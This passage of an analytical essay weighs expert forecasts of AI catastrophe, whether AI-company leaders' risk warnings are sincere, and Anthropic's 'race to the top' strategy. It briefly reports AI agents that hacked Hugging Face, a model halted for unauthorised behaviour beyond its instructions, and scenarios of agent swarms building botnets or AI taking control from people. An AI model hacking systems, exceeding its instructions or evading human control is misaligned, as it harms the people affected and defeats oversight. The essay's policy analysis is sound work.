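I find both arguments persuasive, so I think nobody has a proven skill at predicting AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between the tournament forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions and their beliefs about long-run risks, so an outsider can't use short-run accuracy to choose between the more worried forecasters and the less worried ones. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed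 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### A panel of experts

In November 2025 the same institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The institute surveys them about once a month and also puts many of the questions to superforecasters and members of the public.

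In the panel's first results, forecasts by people who worked in the industry did not differ systematically from those of the computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. Where experts and superforecasters disagreed, the experts tended to expect more progress. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. For example, the experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10%.

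The same report notes that the median expert expects far less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. The widest gap is therefore between a handful of chief executives and nearly everyone else, including many people in their own industry. The chief executives may know something the others don't, or they may have the optimism that led them to found companies. Most of the panel's questions have yet to resolve. Since the more bullish group made more accurate forecasts about AI in the earlier tournament, it would be rash to assume that the median expert is right this time.

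Superforecasters sometimes rate a risk from AI higher than experts do. In the survey that closed in June 2026, participants estimated the chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that forecasters most often had in mind errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks.

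### What 1,580 researchers think

Surveys cover many more people than panels do, but each person gives the questions less thought. The best known are by AI Impacts, in a project led by Katja Grace. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the fourth round of the series, which began in 2016. The researchers answered in December 2024, and the results were already out of date when they appeared in September 2026, because the field moves so fast.

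Grace's team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. They received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. Portfolio adds that staff of frontier AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at such conferences. The survey is therefore a poor source on what insiders think, though it is useful for the views of other AI researchers.

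The most quoted question asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces this wording from the 2023 round. The question also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs, so the answers are not estimates of the chance that AI kills everyone. In 2024 the mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

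The median had doubled from 5% a year earlier, but a fairly small shift in opinion could have caused this. People answer such questions in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half of them say 10% or more. In the 2023 round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* put that share at between 38% and 51%, depending on how the team asked the question.

Nine in ten of the researchers invited did not answer, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. Self-selection can produce high estimates. Before a public event at Harvard on AI's existential risk, the audience's median answer to a similar question was around 50%. But AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which mostly concerns the 2023 round, gives good reasons to think the survey suffers much less from this problem. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", the team paid people to take part, and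 about 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. Researchers who had given little or no thought to machines smarter than humans had the same median as the whole group, 5%, so strong concern about the topic can't explain their answers. The response rate has since fallen from 15% to 10%, so the same checks would be useful for 2024.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, seems to conflict with this, because those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. The two results are compatible if knowing the field's concepts is different from having wondered about its questions. The paper partly attributes the lack of concern to a lack of knowledge. That may be so, but people who find the idea of existential risk silly are also unlikely to read about AI safety.

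Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, uses Grace's survey to argue that experts outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside. The survey shows that the concern extends well beyond the companies, which is evidence against the idea that they invented it. It can't show that the two groups are equally concerned, because it reached few people at frontier companies. In 2023 AI Impacts found medians of at least 5% in both industry and academia, but "industry" included many firms that train no frontier models.

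The researchers also disagree about what to do. Asked what pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current pace. A much larger share, 72%, favoured more safety research. Many more were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making false information easier to spread (83%) than about powerful AI with badly set goals (46%).

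On timing, their record is instructive. They gave the year by which they thought it an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people:

| Survey | Even chance by |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

Unbiased forecasts should be revised in both directions, but all three revisions moved the date earlier, as one would expect if researchers kept underestimating the pace of progress. The tournament's experts also underestimated it. The date depends heavily on the question, though. When Grace and her colleagues asked instead about automating every occupation, the answer was 2098, and they don't know why the two questions give results 56 years apart.

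Newer surveys are smaller. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers, and nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping. This may be the same survey, with those who wanted to stop development also counted. The difference from 2024 does not show a trend, because the questions and samples differ.

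### Insiders disagree about what is already happening

Predictions aside, one might expect insiders to agree on what their own models are doing now. On recursive self-improvement, they don't.

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its own successors. He said this was starting to happen across the industry. A month later, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment, according to Decrypt. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said that AI that helps to build its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's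 recent gains, The News International reported.

Some of this may be a difference in wording. AI could contribute a great deal to a laboratory's gains without raising its overall rate of progress, if the work is getting harder and progress would otherwise have slowed. The share of code that AI writes also doesn't show how much faster the laboratory works. If programming takes up 40% of the time needed to build a new model, and AI makes programming ten times faster, the project takes 64% as long as before, so the laboratory works about one and a half times as fast. If programming takes up 20% of the time, the laboratory works only about 1.2 times as fast. Most of the remaining time would go to waiting for experiments to run and deciding which to try.

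Anthropic may also have sped up while Google DeepMind had not, or Google DeepMind may have changed between October and late November. Each man may instead have described the facts in the way that suited him, since Amodei was arguing for a slowdown and Kavukcuoglu was explaining why new Gemini models were coming out faster. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right. As Anthropic points out, public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so evidence from within the companies is needed.

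Researchers elsewhere are just as divided. In the Cybernews survey, 26.2% said that AI able to improve itself in this way already exists, 21.4% expected it within two years, and 35% thought it would take between three and 25 years. Even if Cybernews had chosen its 103 respondents at random, the true share for the first answer could easily be anywhere from 18% to 35%. Big Technology, an industry newsletter, calls recursive self-improvement a research goal and "not an inevitability".

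This matters for policy because Amodei's case for pacing begins with the claim that progress has sped up. To test this claim, an official would have to ask every company for the same measurement, such as how long a given improvement took this year and last, and how much computing power it used. Asking whether AI "helps" would not test it, because all the companies would say yes.

### Why a record on capabilities doesn't settle the risk

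An insider's estimate of catastrophe depends on more than a forecast of what models will be able to do.

Suppose two researchers both give a 90% chance that AI will do most AI research by 2030. Anna thinks that people would then have a 20% chance of losing control of it, and that a loss of control would have a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe. Her overall risk is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 9%. Ben puts those two chances at 2% and 10%, so his overall risk is 0.18%, a fiftieth of Anna's. If AI does most AI research by 2030, Anna and Ben will have been equally right about capabilities, but that won't show whose estimate of the risk is better.

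Accurate forecasts of the pace of AI progress can still help in estimating its risks. In the June 2026 survey, experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Their median estimate was 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Predicting the pace therefore narrows the range, but only if the experts are right about how risk depends on pace, which no one has tested.

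Waiting to see whether AI causes human extinction doesn't help much in judging forecasts of it. If it happens, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts, and if it doesn't, the evidence may be weak. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years above 10%. If one forecaster says exactly 10% and another says 1%, the first gives a 90% chance of a decade without extinction and the second gives 99%. After such a decade, a listener who began by finding them equally credible should move only from 50% to about 52% in favour of the second.

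Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, sees this as a reason to distrust such claims altogether. She says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims need to be falsifiable, or they start to resemble religious arguments. Big Technology also calls the percentages guesswork, although it accepts that the fears are sincere. Grace concedes in the AI Impacts FAQ that there is little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable, but adds that any policy is a bet on some guess about the future. I think she is right about that, because a government that leaves AI alone on the grounds that the risk is negligible also relies on an estimate that nobody can test, which Khlaaf's standard would rule out too.

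Insiders can make shorter-term predictions that follow from their view of the risk, as Amodei did in September 2026. He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. "Could be capable" is vague, but researchers could test parts of the prediction on an isolated network. Officials should take the rest of his argument more seriously if the best models can do this before September 2027, and have less confidence in his account of how fast the danger is growing if they are still nowhere near it by then.

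## Whether insiders' warnings are sincere

Nobody can say before September 2027 whether Amodei was right about the botnet. His opponents in Washington spend more time arguing that he is insincere than that he is mistaken. Officials learn something from a sincere warning, even though it may be wrong, but they learn nothing from one that a company would issue whether or not the danger existed.

### From the July letter to the November statements

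In early June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

On 28 July employees of the rival companies published a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The signatories wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, after which AI could improve faster than people can understand or control it, and that competition discourages anyone from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down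 yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks so many people could sign because the letter didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

The signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and Google DeepMind, according to a count reproduced by thezvi that uses LinkedIn staff numbers. Employees who did not sign may have disagreed, kept quiet or worked outside research, in sales for example, so the percentages are a poor guide to what researchers think.

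Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model absorbs vast amounts of data. In posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives and said the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its safety methods, confirmed that they believed this and put the chance above 10% within ten years. He rated the risk from present models as low but worried about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, which Anthropic did not yet have a plan to control. A summary in The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) attributes the 10% estimate to Anthropic, but Hubinger gave it as his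 personal opinion.

Amodei published his first essay on pacing four days later, at 10 a.m. Washington time. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Musk, who had not joined the July letter, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Musk's reply did not commit him to anything, and he had little to lose by agreeing, since a slowdown at the frontier might help xAI catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

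### What Amodei and OpenAI asked for

In September Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators employee-level access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and their governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Altman promised the same for OpenAI, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

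Amodei also said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling dangerous AI. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he thinks studying them for an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

A few days later Altman wrote that pacing did not mean stopping and that companies should not wait for new laws before acting. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that OpenAI now prepares a "safety case", a reasoned argument that the work is safe, before certain large training runs.

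On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned to legislation. He wants a federal law under which:

- companies must assess the risks of their models;
- government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models;
- outside evaluators work inside each company;
- a developer waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a new model to build the next one;
- the government can block the training or release of a model that passes certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

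Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* the same day. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, which could be loosened as safety methods improve. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. At the first threshold, the main criterion would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability by perplexity, roughly how badly a model predicts text, together with other tests. OpenAI has begun to publish its own perplexity figures.

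The memo focuses on shared standards for the laboratories, whereas Amodei wants Congress to pass rules that bind every developer. Neither company wants to stop developing AI. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", and OpenAI considers it essential to keep building smarter AI.

### The case for suspicion

*AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes a post in which Sacks bases his charge of regulatory capture on the cost of audits. He points out that Anthropic sells a single family of models and so can spread that cost over all its sales, while a small firm that builds dozens of custom models for businesses might have to pay for dozens of audits. If he is right about Amodei's motives, we would expect the proposals to reach well beyond the frontier companies, and Anthropic to lose interest in any rule that burdens it alone.

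Vance's phrase "Trojan horse" suggests that the request for regulation conceals something else the companies want. The obvious candidates are protection from lawsuits, federal preemption of stricter state laws, and permission for rivals to coordinate. The last is plausible because competition authorities would question an agreement among the biggest sellers of any other product to improve it more slowly, and Amodei accepts that some forms of pacing would need government support for legal reasons. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times suspected a different hidden purpose, which was to keep China down.

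Other sceptics think the warnings are publicity. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC that some of the September messaging could be "PR and marketing" ahead of the companies' share offerings. Warning that an AI model might outwit humanity presumably also suggests to businesses that it can do routine work. If the warnings are publicity, they should cluster before share sales, emphasise the product's power, and be stronger than what the same people say in private.

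A fourth group thinks that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does. The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues objected in 2023 that the open letter calling for a pause focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored exploited workers and stolen data. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's boasts and turns them into fears. If company leaders are trying to distract, they would be expected to resist rules that help people whom AI has already harmed. But criti-hype doesn't require anyone to lie, since a frightened researcher can advertise a product without meaning to.

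### What they believed before they had companies

Amodei worried about superintelligence before his company existed, so he can't have invented the worry to protect it. The best evidence of his sincerity is a 62-page record, which Alexander links to, of a discussion in October 2013. In it, Amodei talked about the danger with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of it, and several others. Amodei did not work in the technology industry at the time. By 2017 he was on OpenAI's small safety team, and he told a podcast that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped they could be made to cooperate. That is close to what he proposed in September 2026.

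Altman has a similar but shorter record. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

The evidence on Brockman gives reason to doubt his sincerity. In 2017 Amodei hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of laboratories might avert an arms race. Hedley told *The New Yorker* that Brockman kept asking how the company would raise more money and win. This is only Hedley's recollection of an old dispute, and Brockman may have changed his mind since. But Brockman also gave $25 million to Leading the Future, which campaigns for light regulation, and then signed a memo calling for limits on AI.

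### What the leavers gave up

Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested (become his to keep). Anyone hoping to profit by talking up Anthropic's value would have waited until November. He still has shares in OpenAI, but he accused OpenAI too. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that the pressure to race would lead it to do so. Someone with a grudge would probably have claimed more. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, though refusing could have cost him $2 million.

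These sacrifices are a costly signal, because they would have put off almost anyone who was pretending. People with sincere opinions also plan their publicity, so Coxon's announcement could be sincere even if Sacks is right that somebody helped to orchestrate it.

The sacrifices of those who left show what they themselves believe, but the only evidence they provide about the leaders' beliefs is their testimony. Coxon says that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press and express them in private. Samuel Marks, who still works at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned, though his word should count for less than Coxon's because he has a job and an employer to defend. If the warnings were advertising, one would expect leaders to express more fear in public than in private, and senior staff to be less concerned than junior staff.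 One would also not expect the warnings to play down the danger, as Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants far stricter limits, complained the July letter did.

### The small print

Amodei's November proposals don't fit the Trojan horse theory. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the new law. A company looking for cover would want to escape state laws and lawsuits above all. Keeping liability also helps people whom AI has already harmed, which counts against the distraction theory. But Anthropic has been less consistent than its chief executive, because its own bill included preemption of state laws.

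Sacks's argument about small firms is more a possible objection to a future law than proof of a motive. Lawfare notes that Amodei repeatedly asks legislators to spare young companies that don't work at the frontier. If Congress copied California's SB 53, which covers only large developers, most small firms with custom models would be exempt. Sacks could fairly reply that Amodei's requests are in an essay, not a bill, and that lawmakers could later lower the thresholds.

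One of Anthropic's requests fits the capture theory better. Willison noticed that Anthropic did not sign an industry letter about open models. The company said it had never sought a ban on such models, but it called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the answers of someone else's model. Distillation might spread dangerous abilities to developers who take fewer precautions, but it also lets competitors copy what Anthropic sells.

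### Delays as evidence

The companies have also held back their own work, at some cost:

| What the company did | What it gave up | Why an insincere company might do the same |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic held back the first Claude | About six months without its first product | To avoid launching something unreliable |
| OpenAI paused part of its training, summer 2026 | Two weeks on models meant for release, and a longer hold on its largest planned run | Its agents had just hacked Hugging Face |
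| OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | An imminent launch | A model that exceeds its instructions can harm customers |
| Anthropic postponed pretraining, November to January | At least six weeks | To gain credit for caution |

The story of the first Claude comes from Amodei's talk at the Council on Foreign Relations. It is stronger evidence than it seems, because few people were watching Anthropic when the events took place and the company had no other product to sell.

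OpenAI's delays are harder to interpret. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that the company used its two-week pause to harden its research systems and widen its monitoring. Brockman said it also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI said it had to weigh GPT-6.1 Astra's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. Customers did not wait long for a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. These steps suggest that OpenAI takes hacking and disobedient models seriously, but a company that dismissed the risk of extinction would also have had good reasons to do much the same after the summer's incidents.

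Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining is more informative, since Amodei says no incident prompted it. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI. By that estimate, Anthropic would lose about as much progress in a six-week delay as it would have in a twelve-week delay in 2025. But outsiders can't check when pretraining would otherwise have started, or whether the company had other reasons to wait.

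The announcement did not hurt shareholders either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to the same story. Investors may have been reacting to something else, and one day's trading proves little, but a delay that leaves the share price higher is not much of a sacrifice. The essay appeared 11 days after the company had sold its shares for $81 billion, which is late to be promoting the sale, although listed companies still care about their share price.

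On the day the leaders endorsed pacing, Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf contrasted this with Anthropic, writing that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay his offering. That is a good jab but a weak argument about sincerity, because an executive who thinks the world needs a cautious company at the front will also want the money to keep it there. OpenAI may also have given up less by waiting. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead of it in the race, so a listing in 2026 might have invited an unflattering comparison.

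### Where conduct falls short of the words

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks of its models, arguing that less cautious rivals would take over if it stopped alone. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in November the company adopted a voluntary 14-day wait before using certain new models to improve their successors. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, calls this a first step, though it is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he wants the law to impose. thezvi credits Anthropic and OpenAI with letting in outside evaluators but finds that neither has given them the full access it promised.

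Both companies have kept releasing more advanced models since they called for a slowdown, as *The Washington Post* noted in a report cited by The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. This is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than people suppose. A company that didn't believe its warnings would keep building, but so would one that believed them and thought its rivals would build something worse, which is how Coxon describes Anthropic. A better test would be whether a company slowed down after its rivals had agreed to do so and the government had made sure they did. A sincere company would, but nobody has created those conditions.

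The companies differ more clearly in their lobbying. When Altman asked the Senate for AI licensing in 2023, OpenAI had been seeking lighter rules in Europe. It later opposed both of California's safety bills, SB 1047 and SB 53. Anthropic asked for a weaker SB 1047 before cautiously supporting it, then backed SB 53. It has also given $40 million to support candidates who want stricter oversight. Its political spending matches its public statements fairly well. OpenAI's record suggests that it supports regulation in general but opposes most of the specific rules legislators propose.

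### Alexander's defence

Alexander rejects the theories of a corporate plot, arguing that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

Besides Grace's survey, Alexander cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the inventors of modern AI, as experts without ties to a major AI company. Bengio is the better example, because Hinton, as Alexander says, worked at Google until 2023 and so belongs with the people who left to speak freely. But outsiders' fears can't show what a particular chief executive feels.

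The argument that insincere warnings would be a stupid plot is strong, because a company that frightens legislators can't control how they respond. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to make the most advanced AI illegal, and in June the government took two of Anthropic's models off the market. But a company can benefit from caution without planning to. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he encourages them to tell the companies they turned down. Since caution helps Anthropic hire, an observer can't tell whether conscience or self-interest motivates that caution. The two motives conflict over commitments like the pledge to halt, which Anthropic gave up.

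Alexander's strongest point is that Amodei worried about AI early on, but those worries are only part of what Amodei now believes. Many people who discussed superintelligence in 2013 never founded an AI company. Investors could fund only those who decided that the answer was to build the technology carefully, and those founders then hired staff who agreed. Self-interest therefore has little to do with Amodei's fear of AI, but it may have a lot to do with his confidence that Anthropic should be building it. He writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Hubinger, with much the same information, puts the risk of extinction above 10%. Hubinger may expect people to make the wrong choices, or Amodei may find it easier to be hopeful about his company's choices because he is its chief executive.

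### The people who say not to worry

Huang, Zuckerberg and Sacks deserve the same scrutiny, because their reassurances also serve their interests. Huang sells more chips if AI development doesn't slow down, Zuckerberg wants to catch up with the leading AI companies, and Sacks's firm owns part of SpaceX.

Zuckerberg's long record is slight evidence that he is sincere. In 2017, years before chatbots were a business, he called people who spread doomsday scenarios about AI "pretty irresponsible", although Facebook already relied on AI. Some of his senior staff disagree with him. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, signed the July letter, as did Dawn Song, a vice president for AI research, and Summer Yue, who directs work on alignment and risk. Sacks's investments don't explain his position well, since he attacked pacing while the head of SpaceX endorsed it.

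None of the three has sacrificed anything by saying that AI is safe, but it is hard to think what they could sacrifice, since a calm engineer has no reason to resign as a worried one might. The absence of sacrifice is therefore weak evidence against their sincerity, though outsiders still have less evidence of it than of Coxon's or Amodei's.

Sacks proposed a test of other people's sincerity. On 12 September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace the frontier without waiting for government, and said that if they didn't, everyone would know it was another bid for regulatory capture. Sixteen days later OpenAI halted a model, and in November Anthropic disclosed its training delay. Sacks still called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. It is hard to see what evidence would change his mind. He may think six weeks is too short to count, but he never said how long would be enough.

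Coxon and Kokotajlo almost certainly mean what they say. Amodei very probably does too, at least about the danger. Altman probably also believes in the danger, though OpenAI's lobbying suggests that his belief has had limited effect on what the company asks of legislators. Huang, Zuckerberg and Sacks are most likely sincere, but they have never had to give anything up for their opinions. Sincerity doesn't make any of them right. Yann LeCun has been as consistently unconcerned as Amodei has been alarmed, so at least one of them has sincerely held a mistaken view for years.

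## Whether company leaders misjudge strategy

A leader can be sincere about the dangers of AI and still choose a bad way to deal with them. Amodei has explained his strategy at length, so outsiders can test each part of it.

Anthropic calls the strategy the "race to the top". In his November essay, Amodei describes how one careful company could make the whole industry safer. It publishes safety techniques that others can use, its responsible practices attract good researchers until rivals have to adopt similar practices, and its reports on risk help the public oversee the industry. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand. He says the strategy does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

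The strategy depends on four premises:

- Other companies and countries will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does.
- A careful company must be at the frontier to influence the others.
- Rivals copy its safety practices.
- The gain in safety outweighs the harm of speeding up the field.

If each of the four premises independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only about 41%. Amodei could therefore be right about most of them and still have the wrong strategy.

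### Whether others would have built it anyway

If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies would keep developing AI. That was much less clear when Anthropic's founders made their choices.

Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her book on OpenAI that he wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, while some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. He planned to build the model quickly but delay its release to leave time for safety work. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020.

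A critic from the AI safety movement argued in September 2025 that Amodei and his circle had acted as "moderate accelerationists". Most of Anthropic's founders had worked on a paper about scaling laws, which predict how much a language model improves with more data, computing power and size. Publishing it showed competitors where to invest. Google had invented the design behind these models but did not commit to scaling it until ChatGPT succeeded, and Hao found that Chinese investors waited too. On this account, the founders said that others would build the technology anyway, but their own work helped lead others to do so.

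The history is good evidence that these leaders made powerful models arrive earlier, perhaps by a few years, but others might have built them anyway. The earlier start may also have helped. Paul Christiano, who worked with Amodei at OpenAI, thinks slower progress would have let unused computing power build up, so that AI might later have improved suddenly. The critic replies that chip makers expanded because AI companies were buying. Karpf rejects claims of inevitability altogether, arguing that laws and markets determine which uses of a technology are profitable.

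### Whether a careful company has to lead

Amodei admits that this part of the strategy has a drawback, because a leading company pushes its competitors to advance in capability as well as in safety. He adds in a footnote that a company behind the leaders can still drive a race to the top, though less powerfully.

Anthropic has not always been so measured. After the September accord it said that "you can't do safety from second place". In October Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, included that remark in a list of nine criticisms, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin also listed $500 billion of computing deals, a team designing Anthropic's own chips, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his call for pacing, but he agreed that the company could have handled some of the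 others better, including the remark about second place.

The best evidence that second place is enough comes from Anthropic's history. In September 2023, when OpenAI had the stronger models, Anthropic published a policy that required stricter safeguards for more powerful models. OpenAI published a similar policy three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic did need to be close enough to the frontier for rivals to take it seriously, and it needed capable models to study, but neither requires it to be first.

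### What rivals copied

Outlook India reports that OpenAI has also copied Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators (outside assessors with employee-level access). In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous essay on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) calls the strategy deeply flawed but accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

Amodei's reply to Calvin contains evidence on the other side. He listed nine decisions that had cost Anthropic business and made AI safer. One was to block so many biology questions that biologists joke about it, though he added that competitors sometimes win customers by advertising their looser limits. Another was to refuse service to companies under Chinese control, and he believes Anthropic is still the only frontier company that does this. These decisions show that Anthropic will give up business for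 the sake of caution, but its rivals did not follow in either case.

Companies have also weakened their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt because less cautious rivals would overtake it, so it evidently did not expect them to make the same pledge. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. Calvin also complained that Anthropic was the first company to write a second, weaker safety framework alongside its main one, with no binding rules on how it uses models internally.

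Rivals seem to copy practices that take little effort or money or that help with recruitment, but not those that would lose them customers or slow them down. The recruitment benefit may itself be partly illusory, since applicants may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. The race to the top has therefore worked best for publishing and testing and worst for holding models back, which would matter most if a model turned out to be dangerous.

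### Whether the safety is worth the speed

As an invented example, suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 20% without Anthropic, and that its example cuts this to 15%. Suppose also that the chance rises by two percentage points for each year sooner that powerful AI arrives because of Anthropic, since everyone has less time to prepare. Anthropic would then do good on balance only if it sped up the field by less than two and a half years. Nobody has measured either effect.

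The possible benefit depends on how hard AI is to control. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is an excellent company to have if careful engineering and good intentions can solve the problem. If the problem is much harder than that, he thinks the outlook is grim whichever company leads. He regards Anthropic's safety culture as relatively strong but still inadequate, so rivals who copied all of it would still not be safe enough, and they would be copying a company that is racing to build superintelligence.

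In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published in January 2026, Amodei warned against "doomerism", which he described as thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way. Mowshowitz replied in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei was using the word as a slur and taking a middle position to appear sensible. Other critics made similar complaints. The complaint is fair, because some people expect disaster for reasons that are not religious.

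One safety researcher who responded to the same essay put the chance that AI takes control from people at about 40%. The researcher expects AI to become vastly more capable than people soon after it automates AI research. People would then be unable to follow what it does, and methods that work on current models would probably fail. The researcher thinks the risk might be about 20% even if Anthropic led by three months and used the time carefully, and that a lead of two or three years would reduce it substantially. The main hope is that AI models will improve safety methods along the way, but the researcher thinks this could fail for several reasons.

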